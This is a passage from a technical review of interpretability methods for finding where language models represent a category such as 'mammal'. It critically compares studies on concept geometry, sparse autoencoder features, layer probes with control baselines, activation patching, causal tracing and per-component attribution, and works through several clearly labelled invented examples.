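In reply, Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described a test that breaks the overlap. The researchers drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so the child's list was no longer contained in the parent's. With this sampling, the nonsense example above gives a cosine of about −0.2. In Gemma, the shuffled vectors were also no longer perpendicular, while the real ones still were. Park also objected to one of the critics' examples, which used vectors for "sadness" and for emotions in general. Estimating "sadness" and "joy" separately gave a cosine of 0.68 between "sadness" and the difference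 of the two, which is far from perpendicular. These checks address overlap and high dimension, but they don't explain where the geometry comes from.

### What word co-occurrence produces by itself

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive nearly the same geometry from a much weaker starting point. They assume only that two words appear near each other more often when they are closer together in WordNet's tree. For each pair of words they measured how far co-occurrence exceeds what the words' frequencies would predict, and found that the excess falls off roughly exponentially with the distance $k$ between them. The fitted curve for organisms is

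$$f(k)=1.967\,e^{-1.235k}$$

so each further step in the tree leaves about 29% of the previous value.

Word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one fixed vector per word, produces vectors whose dot products approximately match this co-occurrence measure. This is enough to create perpendicular differences. For example, "bird" and "fish" are both one step from "animal" on the tree, so in the idealised model their vectors have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. The difference between them is therefore exactly perpendicular to the "animal" vector, even though the model does not explicitly represent a hierarchy.

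No symmetry forces the step from parent to child to be perpendicular to the parent. Nava and Wyart repeated Park and colleagues' cosine test on vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were close to 0 but not exactly 0, even without noise, and the results were similar for Gemma's unembedding vectors. Shuffling the parents gave clearly different values in both cases.

Unlike Park and colleagues' theory, the account also predicts that the main directions of variation among the word vectors should separate broad branches first and finer ones later. As predicted, in a small tree of organisms, the second direction split plants from animals, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart then sampled many three-level trees from WordNet, and vectors from both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the predicted order far better than shuffled vectors did.

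This makes tidy geometry weaker evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. Language models may still use the geometry, and Nava and Wyart say that extending the theory to the training of transformers remains an open problem. They also excluded words with several senses from their candidate categories. Dolphins appear alongside fish in texts about the sea, so a "mammal" direction learned from co-occurrence statistics may well place them too close to fish.

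Both studies concern unembedding vectors, and Park and colleagues' rescaling works only at the final layer, so finding a direction for "dog" at layer 8 requires another method.

### Linear maps from a word to its category

Sakata and colleagues worked with internal layers and with names longer than one token. They call their method linear hierarchical encoding, and it builds on earlier work that approximated relations such as "plays the instrument" with linear maps. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the vector $s$ for the narrower term at its last token in layer 12, and the vector $o$ for the broader term in layer 21, averaged over its tokens. The network's own computation from $s$ to $o$ is non-linear. At each of eight training examples, they calculated its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how every entry of $o$ responds to a small change in every entry of $s$. The average of the eight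 matrices, with an average offset, gives the map

$$R(s)=Ws+b$$

To get a category direction, they ran the map backwards from the category's vector:

$$v_c\;\propto\;\text{average of}\;\;W^{\dagger}(o-b)$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is a pseudo-inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of $W$, and the average runs over examples whose parent is $c$. The result, scaled to unit length, is roughly the direction in which an animal's vector should point for the network to arrive at that category. Because it starts from the category's own vector, the method can produce directions for categories that were absent when the map was fitted, which an ordinary classifier can't do.

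This assumes that the network is almost linear around the examples, with similar slopes for all of them. If the network gets from "dog" to "mammal" differently than from "pangolin" to "mammal", the average slope may be a poor fit for both.

Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate map for each step of each hierarchy, in five domains (places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics). The organism data has 461 animals at the bottom, 87 groups such as Cetacea and Carnivora above them, and six groups including mammals and fish above those. They reported two scores. Accuracy is the share of test items whose vector has its largest dot product with the correct category direction. Causality is the success rate of an edit that subtracts the direction of the true category and adds another one:

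$$h\leftarrow h+\beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})$$

The edit succeeds if the model then gives the new category a higher probability than the old one. On organisms in Llama 3.1 8B, the linear maps did clearly better than both baselines.

| Method | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the members' vectors | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Linear hierarchical encoding | 0.72 | 0.57 |

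The SVM's low score is informative because its training data included some of the test data, which should have raised its score. The averages' scores call for more caution. These are raw averages, without the subtraction that removes what all nouns have in common, so their accuracy isn't a fair measure of the difference of means. Their scores also depend strongly on the prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, their causality on organisms was 0.16 with the multiple-choice prompt and 0.47 with sentences of the form "X is a Y". Sakata and colleagues also chose the layers and the rank of the pseudo-inverse using the same two scores they report, which may slightly inflate the method's results.

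The gap between the scores varies widely between models. These are the results for organisms on the items that all four models answered correctly:

| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The category is nearly as easy to read in Qwen3 14B (2025) as in the 8B model, but edits along the same directions rarely change the answer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear. This fits poorly with their general conclusion that all four models encode hierarchies in a highly interpretable linear form.

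Even a successful edit doesn't show which layer represents the category. The direction comes from layer 12, but the edit changes the vector at the narrower term's last token in every layer, so its effect might depend on layer 5, layer 20, or many layers together. Testing layer 12 would require editing that layer alone.

They also varied how many directions the pseudo-inverse kept. Both scores were best at around 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120 in the four models. This is the size of a subspace that covers a whole step of the hierarchy with all its categories, and "mammal" is a single direction inside it. The peak depends partly on noise. Inverting a map magnifies its weakest directions most, so scores can fall as more directions are kept, even if the weak ones contain some real information.

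Maps fitted on one domain were still fairly accurate on others, but causality dropped sharply, almost to zero for some pairs of domains. A study of mammals should therefore fit its map on organisms. Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the hierarchies have a similar overall shape across domains. They compared the clouds of category directions with a topological measure, which tracks how points join into clusters and loops as one connects more distant points. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. But the category directions had all been passed through a fitted low-rank map and averaged, while the nouns were raw vectors, and that processing could make the category directions look alike.

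This design helps explain the dolphin error from the previous section. One map links "dolphin" to Cetacea, another links groups like Cetacea to mammals or fish, and nothing requires the two to agree. "Panther" happens to be classified correctly at both steps, as Carnivora and then as mammal. The "mammal" direction here belongs to the second map, from groups to classes. To get a direction for "dog", it is better to fit a map directly from animals to classes.

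### Features from a sparse autoencoder

All the methods so far start from labelled words. A sparse autoencoder starts from a large pile of unlabelled residual-stream vectors and learns to rebuild each one from a few directions:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat x$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations $a_i$, so most activations are zero for any given vector. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually held at length one, is the direction of one feature. The method assumes that vectors are sums of a few directions from a large set. Training may not produce a feature for "mammal", so the researcher has to search for one afterwards.

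Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists a promising candidate in GPT-2 small (2019). Feature 7051 is one of 24,576 that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream at the input to layer 1. Layers are numbered from zero, so only one attention layer and one MLP layer have run by that point. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the feature "mentions of mammalian animals", and GPT-4o mini labelled it "terms related to mammals and their classification". The first label suggests a feature for mammals, which should be active at "dog", while the second suggests a feature for talk about mammals, which could be active at "mammal", "species" and "vertebrate" but not at "dog".

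The evidence leans towards the second reading. The direction raises the logits of "mammals" and "mammal" most, and the top ten also includes "reptiles", "primates" and "biologists", but not "dog" or "horse". A feature for zoological writing would be more likely to promote "reptiles" than a feature for mammals would. This list is weak evidence about which inputs activate the feature, though, because it leaves out what later layers do with the direction. The feature's low activation rate is more informative. It is active on 0.013% of tokens, about one in 7,700, and in ordinary web text "dog", "cat", "horse" and their plurals would probably exceed that share by themselves. One could settle the question by running GPT-2 small on neutral sentences with "dog", "whale" and "bat", and on one with "mammal", and comparing the feature's activations.

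If the feature does not activate on "dog", the residual stream could still represent the category there. One reason is feature splitting. A larger autoencoder may replace a general "mammal" feature with several narrower ones, such as features for pets, livestock and whales. No single feature then covers the category, so whether one finds a "mammal" feature depends on the size of the autoencoder.

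The other is feature absorption, in which a general feature exists but a specific one takes over some of its cases. The penalty on activations is enough to cause this. Suppose the vector at "dog" is $m+s$, where $m$ is common to all mammals, $s$ is specific to dogs, and both are perpendicular and have length one. An autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

- a "mammal" feature along $m$ and a "dog" feature along $s$, each with activation 1, for a penalty of 2
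- one "dog" feature along $(m+s)/\sqrt2$ with activation $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41

Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty. That one requires the "mammal" feature to stay off at "dog", and a negative encoder weight on $s$ can keep it off. A rare animal such as a pangolin may have no feature of its own, in which case the "mammal" feature stays active. The resulting feature looks like "mammal" on most of the examples one inspects but is inactive for the most familiar mammals.

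This kind of confusion is especially likely in hierarchies. Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" nearly coincide and may be hard for sparse autoencoders to separate. They suggest using "animal" plus the steps down to each kind instead. For a single category, a simpler precaution is to project the residual stream vector onto the feature's decoder column and ignore the feature's activation. In the example above, the "mammal" feature's activation is 0 at "dog", but the vector's projection onto $m$ is still 1.

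## Finding the layers at which the category appears

Researchers usually find where "mammal" becomes readable by training one probe per layer. They save the vector at the noun after every layer, fit a linear classifier to each layer's vectors, and plot its accuracy on held-out families against depth. A model with 32 layers gives 33 points, counting the embedding.

Suppose probe accuracy starts at 70% for the embedding, reaches 90% by layer 5, stays between 90% and 92% until layer 24 and ends at 85%. It might peak at layer 17, but with only a dozen mammal families, a two-point gap could depend on whether the probe classifies bats correctly. The steep early rise is better evidence, because it suggests the first five layers make "mammal" easier to read.

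In real models, probe performance can vary little between layers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained linear probes to recognise relations between words, including hypernymy, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. Most of the signal was in the middle layers, but the best layer beat the average layer by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

Where probe accuracy levels off, layers may still differ in how easily a probe learns the category. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In one version, the probe predicts each new batch of labels before training on it, and a label that it gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. For 400 nouns, half of them mammals, guessing takes 400 bits. If sending the labels takes 150 bits with layer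 5's vectors and only 90 with layer 12's, "mammal" is easier to learn at layer 12, even if both probes reach 91% accuracy.

### What the probe's accuracy has to beat

A probe can score well by memorising words. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a BERT probe, a small neural network that Ravichander and colleagues trained to decide whether one word was a hypernym (a broader term) of another. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the broader word was new, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new.

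Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's memorisation by training the same kind of probe on a control task, where each word has a random label that stays the same wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be 1, "fox" 0, "eagle" 1 and "hawk" 0. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer linear ones.

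The invented vectors from the section on choosing words show what selectivity can detect. Each was the sum of a family part and a part of the word's own, with nothing that all mammals share. For the random labels above, adding the vectors labelled 1 and subtracting those labelled 0 gives

$$w=s_{\text{dog}}-s_{\text{fox}}+s_{\text{eagle}}-s_{\text{hawk}}$$

These weights classify all four words correctly in new sentences. The probe trained on the real labels does too, so selectivity is zero, as it should be.

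But selectivity is misleading for "wolf". The real probe gives "wolf" a score of 2 because it has learned features that canines share. The control probe gives it 0 because "dog" and "fox" have different random labels. Selectivity therefore looks high, although the vectors still contain no "mammal" part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far when it takes high selectivity to show that a representation encodes the property.

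The remedy is to randomise whatever the test words share with the training words. If the two sets share families, each family should get one random label. If whole families are held out, no probe should predict random labels better than chance, so a control score clearly above chance suggests a leak between the two sets. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) makes the related criticism that the best possible strategy for the original control task is to memorise the known words and guess the most frequent label for new ones.

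*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the controls to its data in this way. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, which depends partly on the state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. For "mammal", a researcher could shuffle the labels among families whose names are about equally common. The control probe could still use word frequency, so any advantage of the real probe would reflect information beyond frequency.

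Low selectivity doesn't prove that the category is absent, either. A probe can easily learn random labels whenever the vector identifies the word, which it usually does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. This score made the probe look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

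A randomly initialized copy of the network shows how much the architecture and the word lists contribute to probe accuracy without training. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the median probe accuracy for 35 WordNet categories in Pythia-160M rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. These probes used the rows of the unembedding matrix, so they don't locate a layer, but the controls are worth copying. Besides shuffled labels, they included a probe given only metadata about each token, which predicted some categories well early in training.

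A model with random weights differs from a trained one in much more than lacking a "mammal" category. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B before and after the researchers trained a taxonomy into them. Clustering the vectors at layer 8 recovered the taxonomy after that training but not before, which rules out the tokeniser and the clustering method as explanations. Exactly this comparison isn't possible for "mammal" in a finished model, but some developers release checkpoints from early in training, which can serve as an approximate baseline.

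The most important baseline for claims about layers is a probe trained on the embedding alone. If that probe classifies 85% of unseen families correctly and the probe at the best layer classifies 91%, the layers have raised accuracy by six percentage points. Comparing the 91% only with chance attributes to the network's computation information that was already in the embedding.

### Why the best layer may not have written the category

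Suppose the layer-4 MLP adds 3 units along the "mammal" direction at every mammal and nothing at other animals. Word frequency also affects the projections onto this direction, which have a standard deviation of 2 within each group. If both groups are normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between their means classifies 77% of words correctly. A head in layer 9 then cancels some of the frequency effect, which reduces the standard deviation to 1 and raises accuracy to 93%. Accuracy is therefore highest at layer 9, although the layer-4 MLP wrote the category.

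The reverse can happen too. Later layers may add unrelated variation along the same direction, and accuracy falls although no component has cancelled anything.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) gets closer to the writing layer by probing only what each layer adds:

$$\Delta_l(x)=h_{l+1}(x)-h_l(x)$$

Its probes predict which abstract rule an example follows, and the researchers train them on one vocabulary and test them on another. The same method could be used at "dog", with the probes tested on unseen families. It would still not show whether a layer writes the category or erases it. If a layer adds −3 along the "mammal" direction at every mammal, a probe can predict "mammal" perfectly from that update. The researcher also has to check the sign of the update along a direction fixed in advance.

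### Early layers in Llama

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) probed the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B with two-word texts such as "An apple". The labels came from a study in which people listed features of objects, such as being edible. Bogdan used 300 objects and 20 common features, and trained separate SVMs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs of each layer.

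The features were most readable in layers 2 to 7 of the residual stream and MLP outputs. Accuracy then declined and rose again in the last layers. It did not peak at the embedding, so the early layers seem to contribute something. Bogdan notes that this may partly come from joining words that the tokeniser had split. Repeating the analysis with only single-token words would test this.

The attention outputs also predicted the features, even though "An" was the only other word. A head at "apple" can attend to "apple" itself and add a transformed copy of its vector, so being able to predict the features from a head's output is weak evidence that the head has computed anything. The cross-validation also didn't hold out whole families, so "pear" could be in the training set when "apple" was in the test set.

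Information that depends on several words peaked in later layers. Whether two things are related was most readable in layers 8 to 12, and whether a four-word analogy is valid was most readable in layers 10 to 15. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each had two peaks, one at layers 12 to 16 and another at layers 25 to 33.

The layer also depended on the token position. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler and probed the last word, the early content was still readable there, but in deeper layers. Similarly, "mammal" could be easiest to read in layer 5 at "dog" but in a much deeper layer at the end of a long sentence.

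### Concept allocation zones

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) studies the whole curve instead of its highest point. The paper appeared in May, and an August revision withdrew several of its claims. It covers 35 models with up to 14 billion parameters and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. None of these is a biological category, and the vectors come from the last token of a text, so the results apply only by analogy to a representation of "mammal" at the token "dog".

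For each concept, Henry compared 250 pairs of contrasting texts with this measure of separation at layer $l$:

$$S(l)=\frac{\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\big)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two group averages. The denominator is the overall spread within the groups, since the trace (tr) of a covariance matrix is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. For the eight animals in the section on finding a direction, the distance is 2 and the summed variance is 4.25, so $S = 2/\sqrt{4.25} \approx 0.97$.

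Adding a third coordinate with a variance of 12.75 in both groups and no connection to "mammal" lowers $S$ to 0.49, but a classifier that ignores this coordinate still gets all eight animals right. $S$ can therefore dip without the model losing any information about the category. Henry acknowledges that $S$ need not follow how well a classifier could separate the groups.

A zone is the stretch of layers between two low points of the curve, with a peak inside it. Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept and model, down from 3.4 in the first version. Every layer belongs to a zone, so belonging to one doesn't show that a layer is important. The number of zones depends on the minimum height for a peak to count. In GPT-2 XL, lowering this minimum from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum raised the total for the seven concepts from 7 to 10.

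Separation builds up over several layers, often with more than one peak. The directions at a shallow and a deep peak were quite different, with average cosines of 0.12 to 0.41, so a "mammal" direction from layer 5 may work poorly at layer 20.

The evidence that the peaks affect the model's computation is much weaker. The data confirmed none of the seven predictions Henry published in advance, including the one that interventions work best in the middle of a zone. Most of the causal tests remove a concept's direction and measure how far the separation falls, which is partly circular. Henry reports one test that avoids this problem by measuring the effect on next-token predictions. Removing the direction at a peak had no more effect on them than removing it at matched control layers.

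### Patching a whole layer

Almeida and colleagues used patching to find out whether narrow concepts appear in earlier layers than broad ones. They wrote 892 source prompts for 241 concepts related to animals, food and trees, such as "turmeric", and tested six models from 2023 and 2024 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

1. Run the model on "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric" and save the vector at "turmeric" after each layer.
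2. Run it on "The color of a cherry is" and record the logit of "yellow".
3. Run the second prompt again with the vector at "cherry" after layer $l$ replaced by the saved "turmeric" vector from that layer, and record the change $\Delta(l)$ in the logit of "yellow".

They then took the five layers with the largest increases and calculated a weighted average of their positions:

$$\text{centre of gravity}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,l_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\Delta(l_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{\Delta(l_j)}}$$

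A concept's centre of gravity is the average over its nouns. Almeida and colleagues compared each broad concept with the concepts directly below it and counted how often the narrower concept had the earlier centre.

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
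| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

In summary, they report that narrower concepts come first in about 61 to 78% of cases. But for animals, which matter most here, only three of the six models fall in that range, and Qwen's result is no better than chance. For trees, Llama 2 has the opposite order.

The tendency for narrow concepts to come first was statistically significant in 14 of the 18 combinations on one test and 16 on the other. Both tests assume the comparisons are independent, but they aren't, because the 131 or so for animals involve only 16 broad concepts and the 45 for trees only six. A single broad concept with a late centre can therefore produce about eight comparisons in which the narrow concept comes first.

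The formula also has a weakness, because its result depends on the overall size of the increases as well as their relative sizes. If the five largest increases are 6, 5, 3, 3 and 3, at layers 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, the centre of gravity is 4.0. Halving every increase moves it to 5.6. If patching broad nouns such as "animal" has weaker effects on questions about colour, they could appear to be located later for this reason alone. The problem is smaller when the five layers are adjacent. Changing the number of layers from five to three, seven or ten made little difference in most cases, but this doesn't test the effect of scale.

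Almeida and colleagues also patched one attention head at a time, replacing its value vector at the noun (the content that the head can pass on from that position). They counted a head as storing the noun if patching it had an effect at least three standard deviations above the median for that prompt. They then computed centres of gravity from the number of such heads in each layer. The share of narrower concepts that came first now ranged from 0% to about 80%, and was significantly above half in only 6 of the 18 combinations. They conclude that concepts are spread across heads, which may be true, but the results would also be erratic if patching a single head usually had too little effect to measure.

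### Did the patch move the category or the noun?

Replacing the whole vector at "cherry" with the one at "turmeric" copies everything the turmeric vector contains, including turmeric's colour, taste, spelling and category. The logit of "yellow" goes up if the colour is copied, whether or not the category "spice" is.

In the earliest layers, the patch mostly swaps the word. For a single-token noun, patching the embedding is the same as typing "turmeric" in place of "cherry". All later layers then process the new word, so the answer changes even though the embedding may contain no usable information about colour. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this, since its linear probes identified the input token very accurately in the earliest layers.

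Patching the noun's vector has no effect in late layers, once other positions have copied the information used for the answer. Whole-vector patching therefore shows how late in the network the answer still depends on that vector. An early centre of gravity for "poodle" might only mean that the model finishes copying information from "poodle" at an earlier layer than from "animal".

A better test would use a prompt about the category and include a swap between two members of the same category. One could patch the vector of "horse" or "trout" over that of "dog" in "A dog is a kind of" and measure the difference between the logits of "mammal" and "fish". The "horse" patch should leave the difference roughly unchanged, and the "trout" patch should reverse its sign. A question about another property, such as where the animal lives, would be a useful control. If the "trout" patch changes that answer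 at the same layers, the test has located the noun rather than its category specifically. Even this test can't isolate the category in early layers, because the model can still work it out from the new noun. Isolating it would require swapping only the part of the vector that represents "mammal".

### Causal tracing of facts about mammals

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject instead of swapping the noun. The noise makes the correct answer less likely. The researcher then restores an original vector, or the original output of an attention or MLP layer, at one position and measures the indirect effect, which is how much of the answer's probability comes back.

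Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, applied this method to about 120,000 statements in three sizes of GPT-2. Two sets of statements were taxonomic, one running from the American crow up through birds to all organisms with complex cells, and the other from the domestic dog up through mammals. Two others covered parts and wholes, using the organ systems of the human body and the systems of a car. The statements at each taxonomic level excluded the level below, so those about mammals left out carnivores. The researchers could trace only the 20 to 23% of statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly.

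In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, these were the MLP layers with the largest average effect at the last token of the subject:

| Level | Layer |
|---|---|
| Domestic dog | 16 |
| *Canis* (wolves, jackals and dogs) | 5 |
| Carnivores | 15 |
| Mammals | 15 |
| Vertebrates and close relatives | 5 |
| Animals | 5 |

The peaks didn't move steadily in either direction as the categories got broader, and birds also peaked at layer 15. These results don't support a "mammal layer" or the order that Almeida and colleagues report. The average effects were also small, mostly under 10 percentage points.

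Burger and colleagues did find similarity in the overall ranking of layers. In GPT-2 XL, the rankings for different levels of the dog hierarchy had an average correlation of 0.76, and those for dogs and birds 0.79. The correlation between either group and a set of unrelated facts from earlier work was just 0.11. They see this as evidence that related knowledge shares broad regions of the network.

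Much of the similarity may come from how the statements were written, which weakens the comparison. Birds and car systems also correlated at 0.62, and the same language models generated all four sets but not the comparison set. In GPT-2 Large, the average correlation within the dog hierarchy was only 0.34. The statements were also about mammals in general, not about membership of the category, so a fact about what whales eat may peak at layer 15 even if the model computes "mammal" somewhere else or doesn't use it at all.

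### Does finding a layer help with editing it?

Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose which MLP layers to edit to change a fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no connection. After they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing effects explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Editing five layers instead of one did not strengthen the connection.

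Among edits with other goals, the clearest positive relationship appeared when the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noised subject, which is much like tracing. Even then, the tracing effects explained only about 3% of the variation.

Burger and colleagues respond that the result casts doubt on the localisation methods but not on the editing methods, since the edits work. They also mention Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If that is right, edits should succeed at many layers, whichever one the model uses.

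Another possible explanation is the additive structure of the residual stream. Suppose the MLP in layer 15 normally writes "mammal" at "whale", and a researcher edits the MLP in layer 6 so that it adds a large "fish" vector there. The model may now call a whale a fish, even though layer 6 never contained information about whales. The edit shows only that later components respond to what layer 6 adds. On this view, tracing could still correctly identify the route the information normally takes, but a successful edit at a layer can't confirm that the model stored "mammal" there.

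## Measuring what each head and MLP adds to the category direction

The residual stream is a sum that includes the output of every head and MLP layer, so a researcher can directly measure how much each one adds to the "mammal" direction at "dog". To do this, the researcher saves each component's output at "dog" and projects it onto that direction. Probing, patching and editing whole layers don't show which component added the category information.

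Let $x^L$ be the vector at "dog" after layer $L$. Its projection onto the unit-length category direction $v$ is the sum of the components' projections:

$$v\cdot x^{L}=v\cdot e+\sum_{l\le L}\Big(\sum_h v\cdot \text{head}^{\,l,h}+v\cdot b^{\,l}+v\cdot\text{mlp}^{\,l}\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and $b^l$ is the output bias of the attention layer, in models that have one. If the parts don't add up to the projection of $x^L$ (apart from rounding), there is a bug in the code. Components after layer $L$ are not included in this sum, so the researcher should choose $L$ beforehand.

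Each head's share can be split further by token position, because the head's output is a weighted sum over positions. In "A dog", part of each head's share comes from "A" and part from "dog". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to measure how much different parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

The head's output has to be the vector that enters the residual stream. Inside a head, the values have fewer dimensions, and an output matrix maps them into the stream. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, translated the heads of GPT-2 medium into vocabulary words before and after this matrix. Only the words obtained after it overlapped with those that the layer's output promoted.

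### Biases and layer normalisation

A bias adds the same vector at every token, so it adds the same amount to the projection onto the category direction for "dog" and "sparrow". The output bias of an attention layer doesn't belong to any single head, so it should be listed separately. The bias of an MLP layer can be counted as part of that layer's contribution.

If the researcher estimated $v$ from the raw stream, the normalisation before later components doesn't affect the sum. Some models, such as Gemma 2, also normalise the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the stream, so each layer's contribution is its normalised output. Splitting an attention layer's contribution among its heads then requires holding the normalisation scale fixed.

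If $v$ comes from normalised vectors instead, the sum of contributions has to account for the normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that one can fold the mean subtraction and the learned weights and biases into the neighbouring matrices. Only the division by the scale remains, and fixing the scale at its value in the run keeps the sum exact.

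With the normalisation scale held fixed, a component's share measures only what it wrote along the category direction, but removing the component would also change the scale. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the category direction is (1, 0) and normalisation divides by the vector's length. The normalised projection is 3/5 = 0.6. A component that wrote (0, 4) gets a share of zero because it wrote nothing along the direction. Without it, the stream would be (3, 0) and the normalised projection would be 1, so the component lowers the projection by 0.4.

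This gap can be large. Baroni and colleagues compared the two measures for every head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 text sequences. On average, the measures differed by 49% of the average size of the effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The difference was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation.

The scale also differs between words. If a component writes 2 units at both "dog" and "sparrow", and the scales are 4 and 5, its shares become 0.5 and 0.4. The difference comes only from the scales, so working with the raw stream is simpler where possible.

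### Comparing "dog" with "sparrow"

The following numbers are invented. They are projections onto a "mammal" direction after layer 10, and any component not in the table adds nothing in that direction. MLP0 is the MLP in layer 0, and so on.

| Component | "Dog" | "Sparrow" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| MLP0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| MLP2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| MLP3 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
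| One attention head | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MLP9 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Total | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The "dog" column alone would be misleading, because a component also writes some of the same output at every other animal, or at every noun. The clearest example is the embedding, which contributes 0.8 at "dog", nearly as much as MLP3, but also contributes 0.5 at "sparrow". Its difference in the last column is the smallest, a third of MLP3's.

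By this measure, MLP0 accounts for 1.6 of the 3.6 units, or 44%. Signed values are clearer than percentages here, though, because the positive differences add up to 4.2, or 117% of the total. MLP9's −0.6 could mean that it erases part of what the earlier layers wrote, in which case their shares overstate how much of it remains at layer 10.

One pair of words is not enough, so a researcher would average each component's output over all the mammals and subtract its average over the other animals. This leads to a trap if $v$ is the difference of means at layer $L$. The direction is then $v=d/\|d\|$, with $d=\mu_{\text{mammal}}-\mu_{\text{other}}$, and the total difference is

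$$v\cdot(\mu_{\text{mammal}}-\mu_{\text{other}})=\frac{d\cdot d}{\|d\|}=\|d\|$$

This is positive whatever the labels mean. With random labels, $d$ is just noise, but the total is still positive and comes mostly from the components whose outputs happen to vary most. The researcher should therefore estimate $v$ on some families of animals and compute the shares on others. The held-out total should then be close to zero if the labels are random.

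### When the direction is slightly wrong

Suppose that the estimated direction contains a little "pet" as well, because the list of mammals had too many pets. Let $u$ be a "pet" direction perpendicular to $v$, and let the estimate be

$$v'=0.96\,v+0.28\,u$$

$v'$ has length one and a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction. Most estimates are likely to be less close. Each component's difference along $v'$ is 0.96 times its "mammal" difference plus 0.28 times its "pet" difference. The values in the "pet" column are also invented.

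| Component | Along "mammal" | Along "pet" | Along the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| MLP0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| MLP2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| MLP3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One attention head | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| MLP9 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Total | 3.6 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

The attention head now comes first, ahead of MLP0, although it wrote only 0.4 units of "mammal". MLP2 drops from second place to below the embedding. The total also rises from 3.6 to 5.4, so a larger total doesn't mean a better direction.

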